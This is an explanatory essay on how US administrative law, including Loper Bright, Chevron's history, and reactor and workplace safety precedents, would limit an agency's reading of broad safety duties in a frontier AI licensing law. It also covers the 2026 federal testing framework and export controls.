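# Limits on how agencies may interpret broad AI safety duties in frontier AI licensing

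## Safety duties, licenses and where an agency's power comes from

A licensing law for artificial intelligence would require developers to get official permission before doing certain things with a frontier model, such as training it, releasing it or selling access to it abroad. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws and bills about them often state the developer's safety duty in general terms and leave a government agency to work out what it requires. In the United States, administrative law limits how far the agency may go. That law applies to nearly everything federal agencies do, and Congress and the courts developed most of it before frontier models existed, in disputes over matters such as reactors, workplaces and drugs.

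### General words and specific requirements

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would put AI companies under a "duty of care". This is a broad safety duty because it obliges a company to be careful without listing the steps. A specific requirement names the step, such as "give the government access to the model 30 days before release", so a company can tell whether it has complied. Under a duty of care, someone first has to decide how much care is enough, and in a licensing system that is usually the agency.

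Turning a statute's general words into a usable requirement can take considerable judgment. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve Board to set standards ensuring that the fees merchants pay banks on debit-card sales were "reasonable and proportional" to the banks' costs. As the Supreme Court recounts in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Board capped the fees at 21 cents per transaction plus 0.05% of its value. To set that cap, the Board had to decide which costs count. Retailers sued within four months, arguing that it had counted costs the statute excludes. A trial judge agreed with them, but an appeals court did not. An agency charged with securing "reasonable measures" against catastrophic risk from AI would face similar choices about which tests a developer must run, who runs them and how long before release.

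Legislators accept this because specific requirements become outdated. A test that suits this year's models may miss what next year's can do, and Congress is slow to amend statutes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. An agency can usually revise its requirements sooner, though perhaps not soon enough. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the government might restrict dangerous models, list flexible rulemaking by agencies as an advantage of licensing. They also warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for such a fast-moving field.

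### Why an agency needs a statute

A federal agency can bind a company only as far as Congress has given it the power to do so by statute, a grant that lawyers call a delegation. It has no general authority to keep people safe. The president can direct agencies in using the powers they have but cannot give them new ones.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine certain models early. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created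 such a requirement anyway. The administration would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and the essay predicts that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt without plausible statutory backing. Mark and Scher took much the same view nine months earlier. They think licensing AI models will require new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress.

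The disclaimer in section 3(c) covers only "this section" of the order, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The order therefore took no existing power away from them, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control power to impose a license requirement on one developer's models.

### Rules, orders and guidance

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 defines, in 5 U.S.C. § 551, the terms used to describe what agencies do. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces these definitions.

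A *rule* is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An *order* is the final disposition of a matter other than rule making, and the definition expressly includes licensing. A *license* is a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission", so the name on the document does not matter. *Licensing* includes granting, denying, revoking and "conditioning" a license. An agency therefore normally issues an order when it attaches a condition to one developer's license, but it makes a rule when it writes the same condition for every future applicant.

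Section 551 does not define "guidance," a common label for statements in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. A statement that interprets the law still fits the section's definition of a rule. Lawyers call it an interpretive rule, and it has no binding force of its own. A legislative rule is binding and normally requires notice and comment, which means the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers the important ones before the rule takes effect.

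Suppose a statute requires developers to take reasonable measures against catastrophic risk, and the agency in charge concludes that reasonable measures must include an audit by an outside firm. The agency could make a legislative rule requiring audits of all developers, which might take a year or more. It could wait for an application and grant that one license on condition of an audit, which is quicker, but other developers learn little from it. Or it could publish guidance saying that it interprets "reasonable measures" to include an audit. Guidance is the fastest option, and developers are in theory free to disagree with it, but a developer that needs the agency's approval next month may feel pressure to comply.

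Commerce has used both general rules and single-company action on AI. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. The rule restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and required licenses for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Commerce imposed the June license requirement in a letter to a single company. Such a letter looks like an order, but it is arguably a rule because the definition of a rule includes the words "particular applicability".

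### How a dispute reaches a court

A company can ask a federal court to review an agency's action if the action is final and has injured the company. Under § 704 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a company generally has to wait until the agency finishes before it can challenge preliminary or intermediate steps. The usual test of finality comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have completed its decision-making, and the decision must settle rights or obligations or have other legal consequences.

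That test can keep courts from reviewing informal pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. If officials only asked and the company agreed, a judge might well find no final agency action, even if the request felt like a condition.

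Once a case is properly before it, the court applies § 706. Judges must "decide all relevant questions of law", which since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) means adopting the reading of the statute that they themselves find best. They must set aside agency action that is

- arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise contrary to law;
- contrary to a constitutional right or power;
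- "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations";
- "without observance of procedure required by law";
- unsupported by substantial evidence, in cases with a formal hearing record;
- unwarranted by the facts, in the rare cases where the court finds the facts afresh.

The section also requires judges to take account of "prejudicial error", so a court need not set aside a rule because of a mistake that harmed no one. While the case is pending, § 705 lets the court postpone the action's effective date to prevent irreparable injury.

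The usual remedy for an unlawful rule is vacatur, which voids the rule for everyone. The federal government has disputed this, arguing that "set aside" only permits a court to stop the agency from enforcing a rule against the party that sued. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself in *Corner Post*, rejected that argument as novel and wrong. The plaintiff was a North Dakota truck stop that thought the Federal Reserve Board had set its ceiling on debit-card fees too high. He reasoned that an order protecting the truck stop from enforcement would not have helped it, because the ceiling regulated banks. Similarly, a business that an AI licensing rule does not regulate, but that suffers because the rule lets developers do too much, would depend on vacatur for any useful relief.

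*Corner Post* is mainly about when the time limit for suing the federal government starts to run. The default limit is six years after the right of action "first accrues". The Board published its fee rule in 2011, and the truck stop joined a suit in 2021. The lower courts held that the six years began at publication and ended in 2017, a year before the truck stop opened. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that the period begins when the final agency action injures the particular plaintiff. On that reasoning, a company that starts up in 2034 and is immediately subject to a 2027 AI licensing rule could challenge the rule until 2040.

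Justice Jackson, dissenting, warned that the decision would devastate the functioning of the federal government. Justice Barrett's majority opinion gives two answers that seem fairly strong. Major rules usually draw a lawsuit at once, so later courts will often have a precedent to follow, and a regulated company could always defend itself in an enforcement case by arguing that the rule, however old, exceeded the agency's power. Congress can also shorten the six-year period, which applies only where no other statute sets a different limit. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives the example of certain challenges under the Clean Water Act, which a plaintiff must bring within 120 days.

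### The position in December 2026

No federal statute in force in early December 2026 requires a license to develop or release a frontier model as such. Several pending bills would add federal duties, and one of the bills Saxena counts would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described federal policy as resting largely on voluntary testing and agencies' existing powers. It left it to Congress to consider whether testing before release should become mandatory.

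The Commerce Department made the most direct use of an existing power in a June 12 letter to the developer Anthropic. The letter required a license before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown called this step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials have also treated an AI developer as a supply-chain risk, which led to two court rulings.

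In addition to these powers, the government has a voluntary framework, which Executive Order 14409 called for. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers.

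Whether this amounts to licensing is in dispute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Congressional Research Service, writing before the framework was complete, treated it as voluntary and worried that major developers might decline to take part. The definition in § 551 is broad enough that a scheme could be a license even if it is called voluntary. The answer depends on whether a developer that stays out can still release its model without facing consequences. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that it cannot, but that release came before the framework was final, and outsiders cannot check the framework's terms because the administration has not published it.

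### Power and procedure

Two objections can defeat a license condition. The first is that the agency lacked the power to impose it, which is the "statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations" ground in § 706. The second is that the agency had the power but used it improperly, for instance by announcing a new binding obligation without notice and comment.

The June letter raised questions of both power and procedure. On power, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether the export regulations cover the models. On procedure, members of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, how the letter had come about. He replied that other agencies had not reviewed it and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. He may be right, but that would not help Commerce if the regulations do not cover the models.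 Commerce has withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), so no court needs to settle either question to free the models from them.

The two objections lead to different results. If a court finds that an agency lacked the power to impose a license condition, the agency cannot fix the problem with a better process and must find another statute or ask Congress for one. If the court finds only a procedural fault, the agency can often publish a proposal, take comments and adopt the same condition again. The time limits for suing may also differ. In a footnote to *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court left open whether a company that did not exist when an agency made a rule can challenge the procedure the agency used. A new company may therefore be able to challenge an old licensing rule for exceeding the statute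 but not for faulty notice. Judges can also disagree about which type of claim a company has made. The dissent in *Corner Post* called the truck stop's claims procedural, while the majority held that its central claim, that the rule conflicted with the statute, was a standard substantive one.

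## How courts decide what a broad safety term means

An agency's power to impose a license condition usually depends on the meaning of a few words in its statute. Suppose the agency in the earlier example, which reads "reasonable measures" to include an outside audit, makes the audit a license condition and a developer sues. The developer argues that its own testing was reasonable and that the statute never mentions auditors. Until 2024, the agency could win by showing that the words were ambiguous and that its reading was permissible. Now it must show that the best reading of the statute supports an audit requirement, or that Congress left the choice to the agency.

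### The two steps of Chevron

The earlier method came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat all the equipment in one industrial grouping as a single source, as if it were under a bubble, so a plant could add a polluting unit and offset its emissions elsewhere in the plant. Environmental groups argued that the statute did not mean this.

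The Supreme Court sided with the EPA and set out a two-step test for such cases. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge had to follow Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The agency could later switch to another permissible reading and receive the same deference.

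The auditing condition would have had a good chance under this test, because "reasonable measures" leaves open whether a developer needs an auditor. But the Court added exceptions over time. Agencies generally had to adopt a reading through notice and comment or a formal hearing before judges would defer to it. Judges also withheld deference on questions of deep economic and political significance, which fall under the major questions doctrine. The Court last deferred under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts still had to follow it and continued to defer.

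### Loper Bright and the best reading

Fishing companies brought the cases that ended *Chevron*. They objected to a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. Lower courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron* and sent the cases back to the lower courts.

Chief Justice Roberts based the majority opinion on the Administrative Procedure Act. Under Section 706, courts decide questions of law. The section sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and findings of fact but none for its legal interpretations, and Roberts thought Congress would have included one if it had wanted to. Courts must also interpret "constitutional and statutory provisions" under the section, which doesn't distinguish between the two, and courts do not defer to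 agencies about the Constitution. Because these arguments concern a statute, Congress could presumably write deference back into the law. Justice Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Constitution forbids such deference.

Courts had come to justify *Chevron* by presuming that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it wants the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Roberts called this presumption a fiction, because many ambiguities are accidental and judges routinely resolve them in cases that involve no agency. In his view, a statute has one best meaning, which a court can find with the usual tools, and an agency's reading that falls short of it "is not permissible". The government argued that agencies know their subjects better than courts do. The Supreme Court answered that judges regularly handle technical statutes with help from the parties, and that an agency can inform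 a court without binding it.

An agency may still be able to require audits, because the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice.

### Three ways to give an agency discretion

*Loper Bright* describes three ways Congress can give an agency discretion. In the first, Congress tells the agency to define a particular term. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear law that requires companies to report a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". An AI statute could likewise tell an agency to define "catastrophic risk".

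Congress can also empower an agency to make rules that "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, a phrase the Court took from an 1825 decision. Or it can have the agency regulate under a word that leaves it flexibility, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Court's footnote quotes a provision directing the EPA to regulate certain power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

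If a court finds a delegation, it must still confirm that the Constitution allows the delegation, determine its limits, and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. The developer in the audit case would then have to argue that "reasonable measures" could not cover audits, or that the agency poorly explained why it required them. The developer could no longer win just by persuading the judge that in-house testing is the better policy.

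### Where discretion ends

The EPA had already lost a well-known case over the power-plant provision. It had refused to consider cost in deciding that it was appropriate and necessary to regulate the plants' emissions of mercury and other hazardous pollutants. The agency estimated that the rule would cost about $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could quantify from cutting those pollutants came to $4 million to $6 million. It expected far larger benefits because the same controls would also reduce other pollution.

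In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. Justice Scalia accepted that "appropriate" is a broad word that leaves agencies discretion, but held that it requires some attention to cost, since a rule that does much more harm than good is hardly appropriate. The dissenters agreed that the EPA had to weigh cost at some point, but thought it enough that the agency had done so later, when it set the emission limits. The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis and let the EPA decide how to account for cost.

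The EPA lost even though *Chevron* deference still applied at the time. The decision would give a developer a fairly strong argument against an agency that refused to consider the cost of audits, because "reasonable" suggests a comparison of burdens and benefits at least as plainly as "appropriate" does. It would help much less against an agency that considered the cost and judged audits worth it.

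The check on reasoning is arbitrary-and-capricious review, and its leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. They then repealed the requirement because manufacturers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary, since the regulators had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it

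- relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider;
- ignores an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that runs against the evidence;
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

An agency that required AI audits would need to explain why developers' own tests are not enough and whether enough qualified auditors exist. If developers had proposed a cheaper alternative, such as giving government testers access to the model, the agency would need to respond to that proposal. The judge would not have to agree with the agency's conclusion.

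### Is "reasonable measures" a delegation?

A sentence requiring developers to take "reasonable" measures describes what developers must do and does not, on its own, give the agency power to decide what "reasonable" means. The Supreme Court includes "reasonable" in its list of flexible words, but it describes those words as limiting how an agency may regulate. The law on debit-card fees fits that description because it requires the Federal Reserve Board to set standards for a "reasonable" fee. For centuries, judges and juries have decided what reasonable care requires in negligence suits that involve no agency.

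Regulatory statutes often contain a clause that lets the agency make whatever rules are "necessary" to carry them out. If that clause makes each broad word in the statute a delegation of authority to the agency, the agency can usually require the audit. The closest decision on this point is the Federal Circuit's *Lesko v. United States* (2025), in which the judges split seven to four.

Jillian Lesko, a nurse with the Indian Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic, sought pay for extra hours that she said supervisors had required. A 1945 statute grants federal employees pay for overtime "officially ordered or approved". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) requires the order or approval to be in writing, under a rule its predecessor adopted four days after the statute passed. Lesko did not allege that she had anything in writing.

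All eleven judges agreed that the statutory words, taken alone, cover spoken orders as well as written ones. The majority gave OPM's reading of those words no deference. It reasoned that "officially" implies some formality but doesn't specify which, and that Congress had authorized OPM to make regulations "necessary for the administration" of that part of the law. The majority treated this as both a power to fill up details and a flexible delegation, comparing "necessary" with the wording of the power-plant provision. It then considered whether the rule requiring written orders was necessary. The government argued that the rule prevents unexpected claims, provides proof and makes spending easier to track, and Lesko did little to dispute this.

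Judge Stoll, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the rulemaking clause covers more than a dozen statutes full of broad terms. She argued that Congress could not have meant to let OPM narrow them all by declaring it necessary. Another subsection of the overtime law, on border patrol agents, expressly requires approval "in writing", so she reasoned that Congress knew how to require it. She accepted that OPM may fill administrative gaps, but she distinguished the writing rule from rules about how employees prove their hours because, in her view, it changed which hours the government had to pay for.

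The majority's reasoning applies well to the audit condition. "Reasonable measures" requires some level of care without specifying the steps, much as "officially" requires a formality without specifying which one. Under the dissent's reasoning, a developer that tested its model thoroughly in-house has taken reasonable measures in the ordinary sense, and the agency may not put it in breach by adding a step. If Congress had expressly required audits from some developers elsewhere in the statute, the dissenters would also be reluctant to read the same duty into a general phrase that covers the rest.

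*Lesko* is only moderate evidence of how a court would decide an AI case. The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals and certain claims against the government, so a licensing dispute would probably go to a court that is not bound by its decisions. OPM was also setting a formality for the government's own payroll, whereas an audit rule would impose costs on private companies. Still, the decision appears to have some standing. The *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026), an update to a law school casebook, presents it in a note directly after *Loper Bright*. The three 2026 Supreme Court decisions in the supplement's table of cases appear under other topics.

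"Unacceptable risk" is probably easier to treat as a delegation, because how much danger a country should accept looks like a policy choice. This is especially true if the statute denies a license whenever the agency *finds* a model's risk unacceptable, since that wording closely resembles the power-plant provision. If the statute simply prohibits releasing models that pose an unacceptable risk, without naming who decides, a judge might have to define the term. That would be awkward but possible, since courts already decide in negligence suits whether a person created an unreasonable risk.

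### Terms that courts construe themselves

A general rulemaking clause did not have the same effect in the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Gun Control Act lets the government make rules "necessary to carry out" its provisions. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) used this power to extend the act's licensing, record-keeping and background-check duties to kits of parts that buyers assemble into guns at home. Police had asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these untraceable guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Manufacturers and others sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the act covers no kits at all.

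The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two, and Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion relied mainly on the Court's own reading of the statute. The act covers any "weapon" that someone can readily convert to fire. One kit contained everything needed for a pistol, and a person who had never seen it built a working gun in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished one, as when someone calls an unassembled IKEA kit a table. The act also counts starter guns as weapons, although they need similar work before they can fire bullets.

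He added that ATF had for decades read another term, the "frame" of a gun, to include some unfinished frames. He counted this consistent view as evidence of the statute's meaning, one reason among several, but did not defer to it.

Justice Jackson described the Court's task differently in a concurrence. She wrote that because Congress had delegated rulemaking power, the Court should ask only whether ATF had crossed a statutory boundary, not whether judges would have made the same choices. She read the majority opinion as consistent with this, but the majority did not adopt her description.

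The difference from *Lesko* may lie in the wording. A judge can work out the ordinary meaning of "weapon" and "frame", which name things, but "officially" refers to a procedure that somebody has to design. An AI licensing law would contain both kinds of terms. A judge would probably decide independently what counts as a "frontier model" or a "release", even if the statute gave the agency wide discretion over safety measures.

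*VanDerStok* also shows that an agency can win the first case without establishing how far its power goes. The challengers accepted that they had to show the rule was inconsistent with the statute on its face, so one clearly covered kit was enough to defeat them. The Supreme Court said some kits may be too incomplete to count as weapons and left those for later cases. Similarly, developers might fail to overturn a broad definition of "frontier model" before it takes effect, but one of them might still show later that the agency cannot apply it to a particular small model.

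### Technical judgments

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court divided authority over a single statutory requirement between courts and the agency. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects. The Surface Transportation Board produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages for an 88-mile railroad line that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Board noted that the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast but did not fully analyze either. An appeals court threw out the statement and the Board's approval of the line.

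All eight participating justices voted to reverse, though three did not join Justice Kavanaugh's opinion. He cited *Loper Bright* for the point that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law. The agency decides, as a factual matter, which details a particular statement needs, and courts should defer to its choices so long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

If courts applied this approach to an AI statute that requires an "adequate evaluation" before release, a judge would decide whether the phrase can cover dangers that arise only after someone else modifies the model. The agency would decide which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and how hard testers should try to draw out dangerous abilities. The comparison is imperfect because the environmental statute requires only a report and lets the agency approve a harmful project, whereas a license condition binds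 the developer. A judge may more closely scrutinize an agency that uses technical judgment to restrict what a company can do.

An agency's expertise can also influence a court on the legal question, through *Skidmore* respect. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a dispute over whether workers earned overtime while waiting for fire alarms, the Supreme Court held that an agency's opinion does not control a judge but may persuade one. The opinion's weight depends on how thorough the agency was, how good its reasoning is and whether its position has stayed the same. The Court kept this principle in *Loper Bright* and added that an agency's interpretation may be especially informative when it "rests on factual premises within" the agency's expertise.

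Suppose the AI agency concludes that an evaluation is adequate only if testers first switch off the model's safeguards, because tests with the safeguards on understate what a determined attacker could do. A court would want the agency's help with factual claims like the one about attackers. But whether the statute requires such tests is a legal question, and a judge who accepts the agency's factual claim may still decide that it does not.

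*Skidmore* is likely to help a new AI agency less than an established one. ATF could point to classification letters from the early 1990s. A new agency has no such record, and if it keeps up with the technology, it will revise its views often, which makes each reading of the law less persuasive. If Congress delegated the question to the agency, it could change its requirements and keep its discretion, provided it explained the change. The agency therefore has a strong reason to argue for delegation and treat *Skidmore* as a fallback.

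### How much Loper Bright changed

Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, thought the change was very large. She warned that courts would take control of policy questions on which they have no expertise or accountability, such as which rules will constrain AI. The majority's list of delegations suggests a smaller change, at least for statutes with words like "reasonable". When a court finds a delegation, its review of the agency's choice looks rather like the second step of *Chevron*.

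Later decisions have not settled how much courts should defer to agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Leans on Loper Bright to Protect 'Ghost Gun' Rule* called it remarkable that the majority in *VanDerStok* cited *Loper Bright* as a reason to give an agency's view some weight. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, saw a conflict in the railroad case between the Court's growing hostility to agencies and its long record of reading the environmental statute narrowly. In his subtitle, he mocks how quickly sweeping deference became a "bedrock principle".

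Others find the decisions consistent. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* suggests they may be complementary, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies taking the lead on technical and policy judgments. Bendisz, in *Administrative Law's Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, considers whether the Court is moving toward a theory Jeffrey Pojanowski set out in 2020 to make room in the administrative state for both legislative supremacy and the rule of law.

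The division of labor is coherent in principle but hard to apply to a phrase like "reasonable measures", where deciding what the words mean is nearly the same task as deciding what developers should do. Much of the dispute is therefore now about whether a statute delegates authority at all. When the Federal Circuit asked for briefs in *Lesko*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce offered a framework for interpretation and delegation without taking a side on overtime, as its lawyer explained in Notice & Comment's *Making Sense of Statutory Interpretation and Delegation After Loper Bright*.

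The history of the overtime rule is some evidence that little has changed. The Federal Circuit upheld the rule in 2004 by deferring under *Chevron* and upheld it again in 2025 without deferring, though four judges would have struck it down the second time. The agencies also won in *VanDerStok* and *Seven County*, but three cases are too few to show a trend, and none involved a new agency defining a safety duty for the first time.

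In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court declined to reopen earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, and it held that a court cannot overrule them just because they relied on *Chevron*. Those decisions do not interpret any AI statute, but lawyers can still cite them to show what courts have allowed agencies to require under similar wording.

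## What courts have let agencies read into safety duties for reactors, workplaces, aircraft and drugs

Congress has not passed a federal frontier AI statute, so no court has ruled on a license condition under one. But courts have ruled for more than sixty years on similar wording in the laws on nuclear reactors, workplaces, aircraft and drugs, and agencies have won most of the leading cases. In two of the best-known nuclear cases, the agency was defending a lenient reading of its duty, so those wins are less useful to an AI agency that wants to demand more than developers offer.

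### Adequate protection from reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run nuclear plants. Under section 182(a), a company seeking an operating license must supply whatever information the government needs to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define adequate protection, and Congress left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission, which it replaced in the 1970s with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

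The first major dispute was over when the Commission had to find a reactor safe. A company wanted to build an experimental breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Commission could not yet say that the finished plant would be safe. Its regulations allowed it to issue a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at the site without undue risk, and to leave the definitive finding until the company asked to operate the plant. Three labor unions objected that the Act required the definitive finding before construction.

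In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Atomic Energy Commission's reading of its safety duty. The Atomic Energy Act clearly required some safety finding before construction but did not specify how firm it had to be. The Court deferred to the Commission partly because officials had adopted their reading while getting a new statute to work, and partly because the congressional committee overseeing atomic energy had heard about the procedure many times without asking for a change. Reactor technology was also developing quickly, and engineers might solve open problems during construction.

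Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, thought the later finding would come too late. After a company has spent millions on a reactor, he argued, the agency is under pressure to approve it, because no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The majority answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the Commission had no authority to consider the money already spent.

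An AI agency could divide a license in the same way, allowing training after a preliminary showing and requiring full evidence of safety before release. *Power Reactor* would support this fairly well if the statute, like the Atomic Energy Act, treated the two stages separately. Douglas's objection would also apply, because a developer that has paid for a large training run will press hard to release the model.

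The next case concerned which dangers a reactor applicant must guard against. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, intervened when a utility applied to build two reactors about 25 miles south of the city. He wanted the utility to show that the reactors could withstand an attack from Cuba. The Commission refused to hear the issue and later wrote its refusal into a rule. It reasoned that civilian companies could not design a plant to withstand the full range of modern weapons, that defense was the military's job and that much of the relevant information was secret.

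In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit upheld both the permits and the rule. The court found no sign that Congress had meant "the common defense and security" or "the health and safety of the public" to include enemy attack, though Siegel's reading of those words was plausible. It read the defense standard as covering matters such as keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands, and the safety standard as covering industrial accidents. It also called the Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency.

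*Siegel* could help an AI agency that wanted to leave a danger out of its license reviews. For instance, the agency might decide that the government, rather than licensees, should stop foreign intelligence services from stealing models. That decision would be harder to defend if Congress clearly had theft in mind when it wrote the statute.

In both cases the license applicant sided with the agency, and outsiders wanted stricter treatment. A better example of an agency restricting companies is the Third Circuit's *Westinghouse Electric Corp. v. NRC* (1979). In 1977 the NRC suspended its decisions on recycling plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The suspension was for about two years and halted license applications by Westinghouse and another company. President Carter had asked for the delay because recycling could help spread nuclear weapons, and the government wanted time to study fuel cycles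 with less of that risk. The NRC reasoned that the Act required it to consider the common defense in every licensing decision, and that continuing before the studies were finished would waste effort.

The court held that the NRC had acted within its authority. An AI agency that paused applications at the White House's request would surely cite this decision, but the agency would need a statute that makes national security part of the licensing standard. A pause tied to a study with an expected end is probably easier to defend than an open-ended one.

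### Whether adequate protection depends on cost

Reactor safety improves after a plant opens, so the NRC sometimes orders owners to modify plants it has already licensed, which is known as backfitting. By the early 1980s, some official reviews blamed the NRC's backfitting rule for letting old plants go without needed improvements, while others blamed it for letting the NRC impose expensive changes indiscriminately. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule, under which it would order a change only if it substantially increased safety and the benefit justified the cost. The rule made exceptions for changes necessary for adequate protection. But the NRC told the court reviewing the rule that it would still weigh costs if it later tightened its definition of adequate protection.

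In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. Section 182(a) mentions only health and safety, so the court held that the NRC must ignore cost both when it defines adequate protection and when it applies the definition to a plant. Section 161 of the Act lets the NRC make rules it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health or minimize danger. The court read this as a separate power to demand more than adequate protection, and held that the NRC may weigh costs when using it. Adequate protection still leaves some risk, so the NRC does not have to close every plant that could conceivably fail.

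Judge Williams agreed about section 161 but did not join the discussion of section 182(a). He called that discussion dictum, meaning it was not needed to decide the case, because the parties did not disagree about that section. In 1988 the NRC issued a revised rule that expressly excluded costs from decisions about adequate protection, and a court upheld this version.

If an AI statute copied the phrase "adequate protection", the agency could order new safeguards for a model already on the market, and the developer could not avoid them by showing that they were expensive. In *Michigan v. EPA*, by contrast, the Court read the word "appropriate" to require the agency to consider cost. A developer would much prefer a statute that requires "reasonable measures".

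### Benzene and significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers employers in nearly every industry but does not license them. It lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic substances, OSHA must choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material harm to health.

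Benzene, a chemical found in motor fuel and solvents, causes leukemia at high exposures. OSHA presumed as a general policy that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe, so it set each limit at the lowest level industry could achieve. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy did not require any. OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million and spend roughly another $200 million in the first year. The change would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

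The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case, 1980). No opinion had a majority, but Justice Stevens's plurality opinion became the leading one. He wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a *significant* risk, and that a standard would reduce it, before setting that standard. The agency had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and could not make industry prove that some level of benzene was safe.

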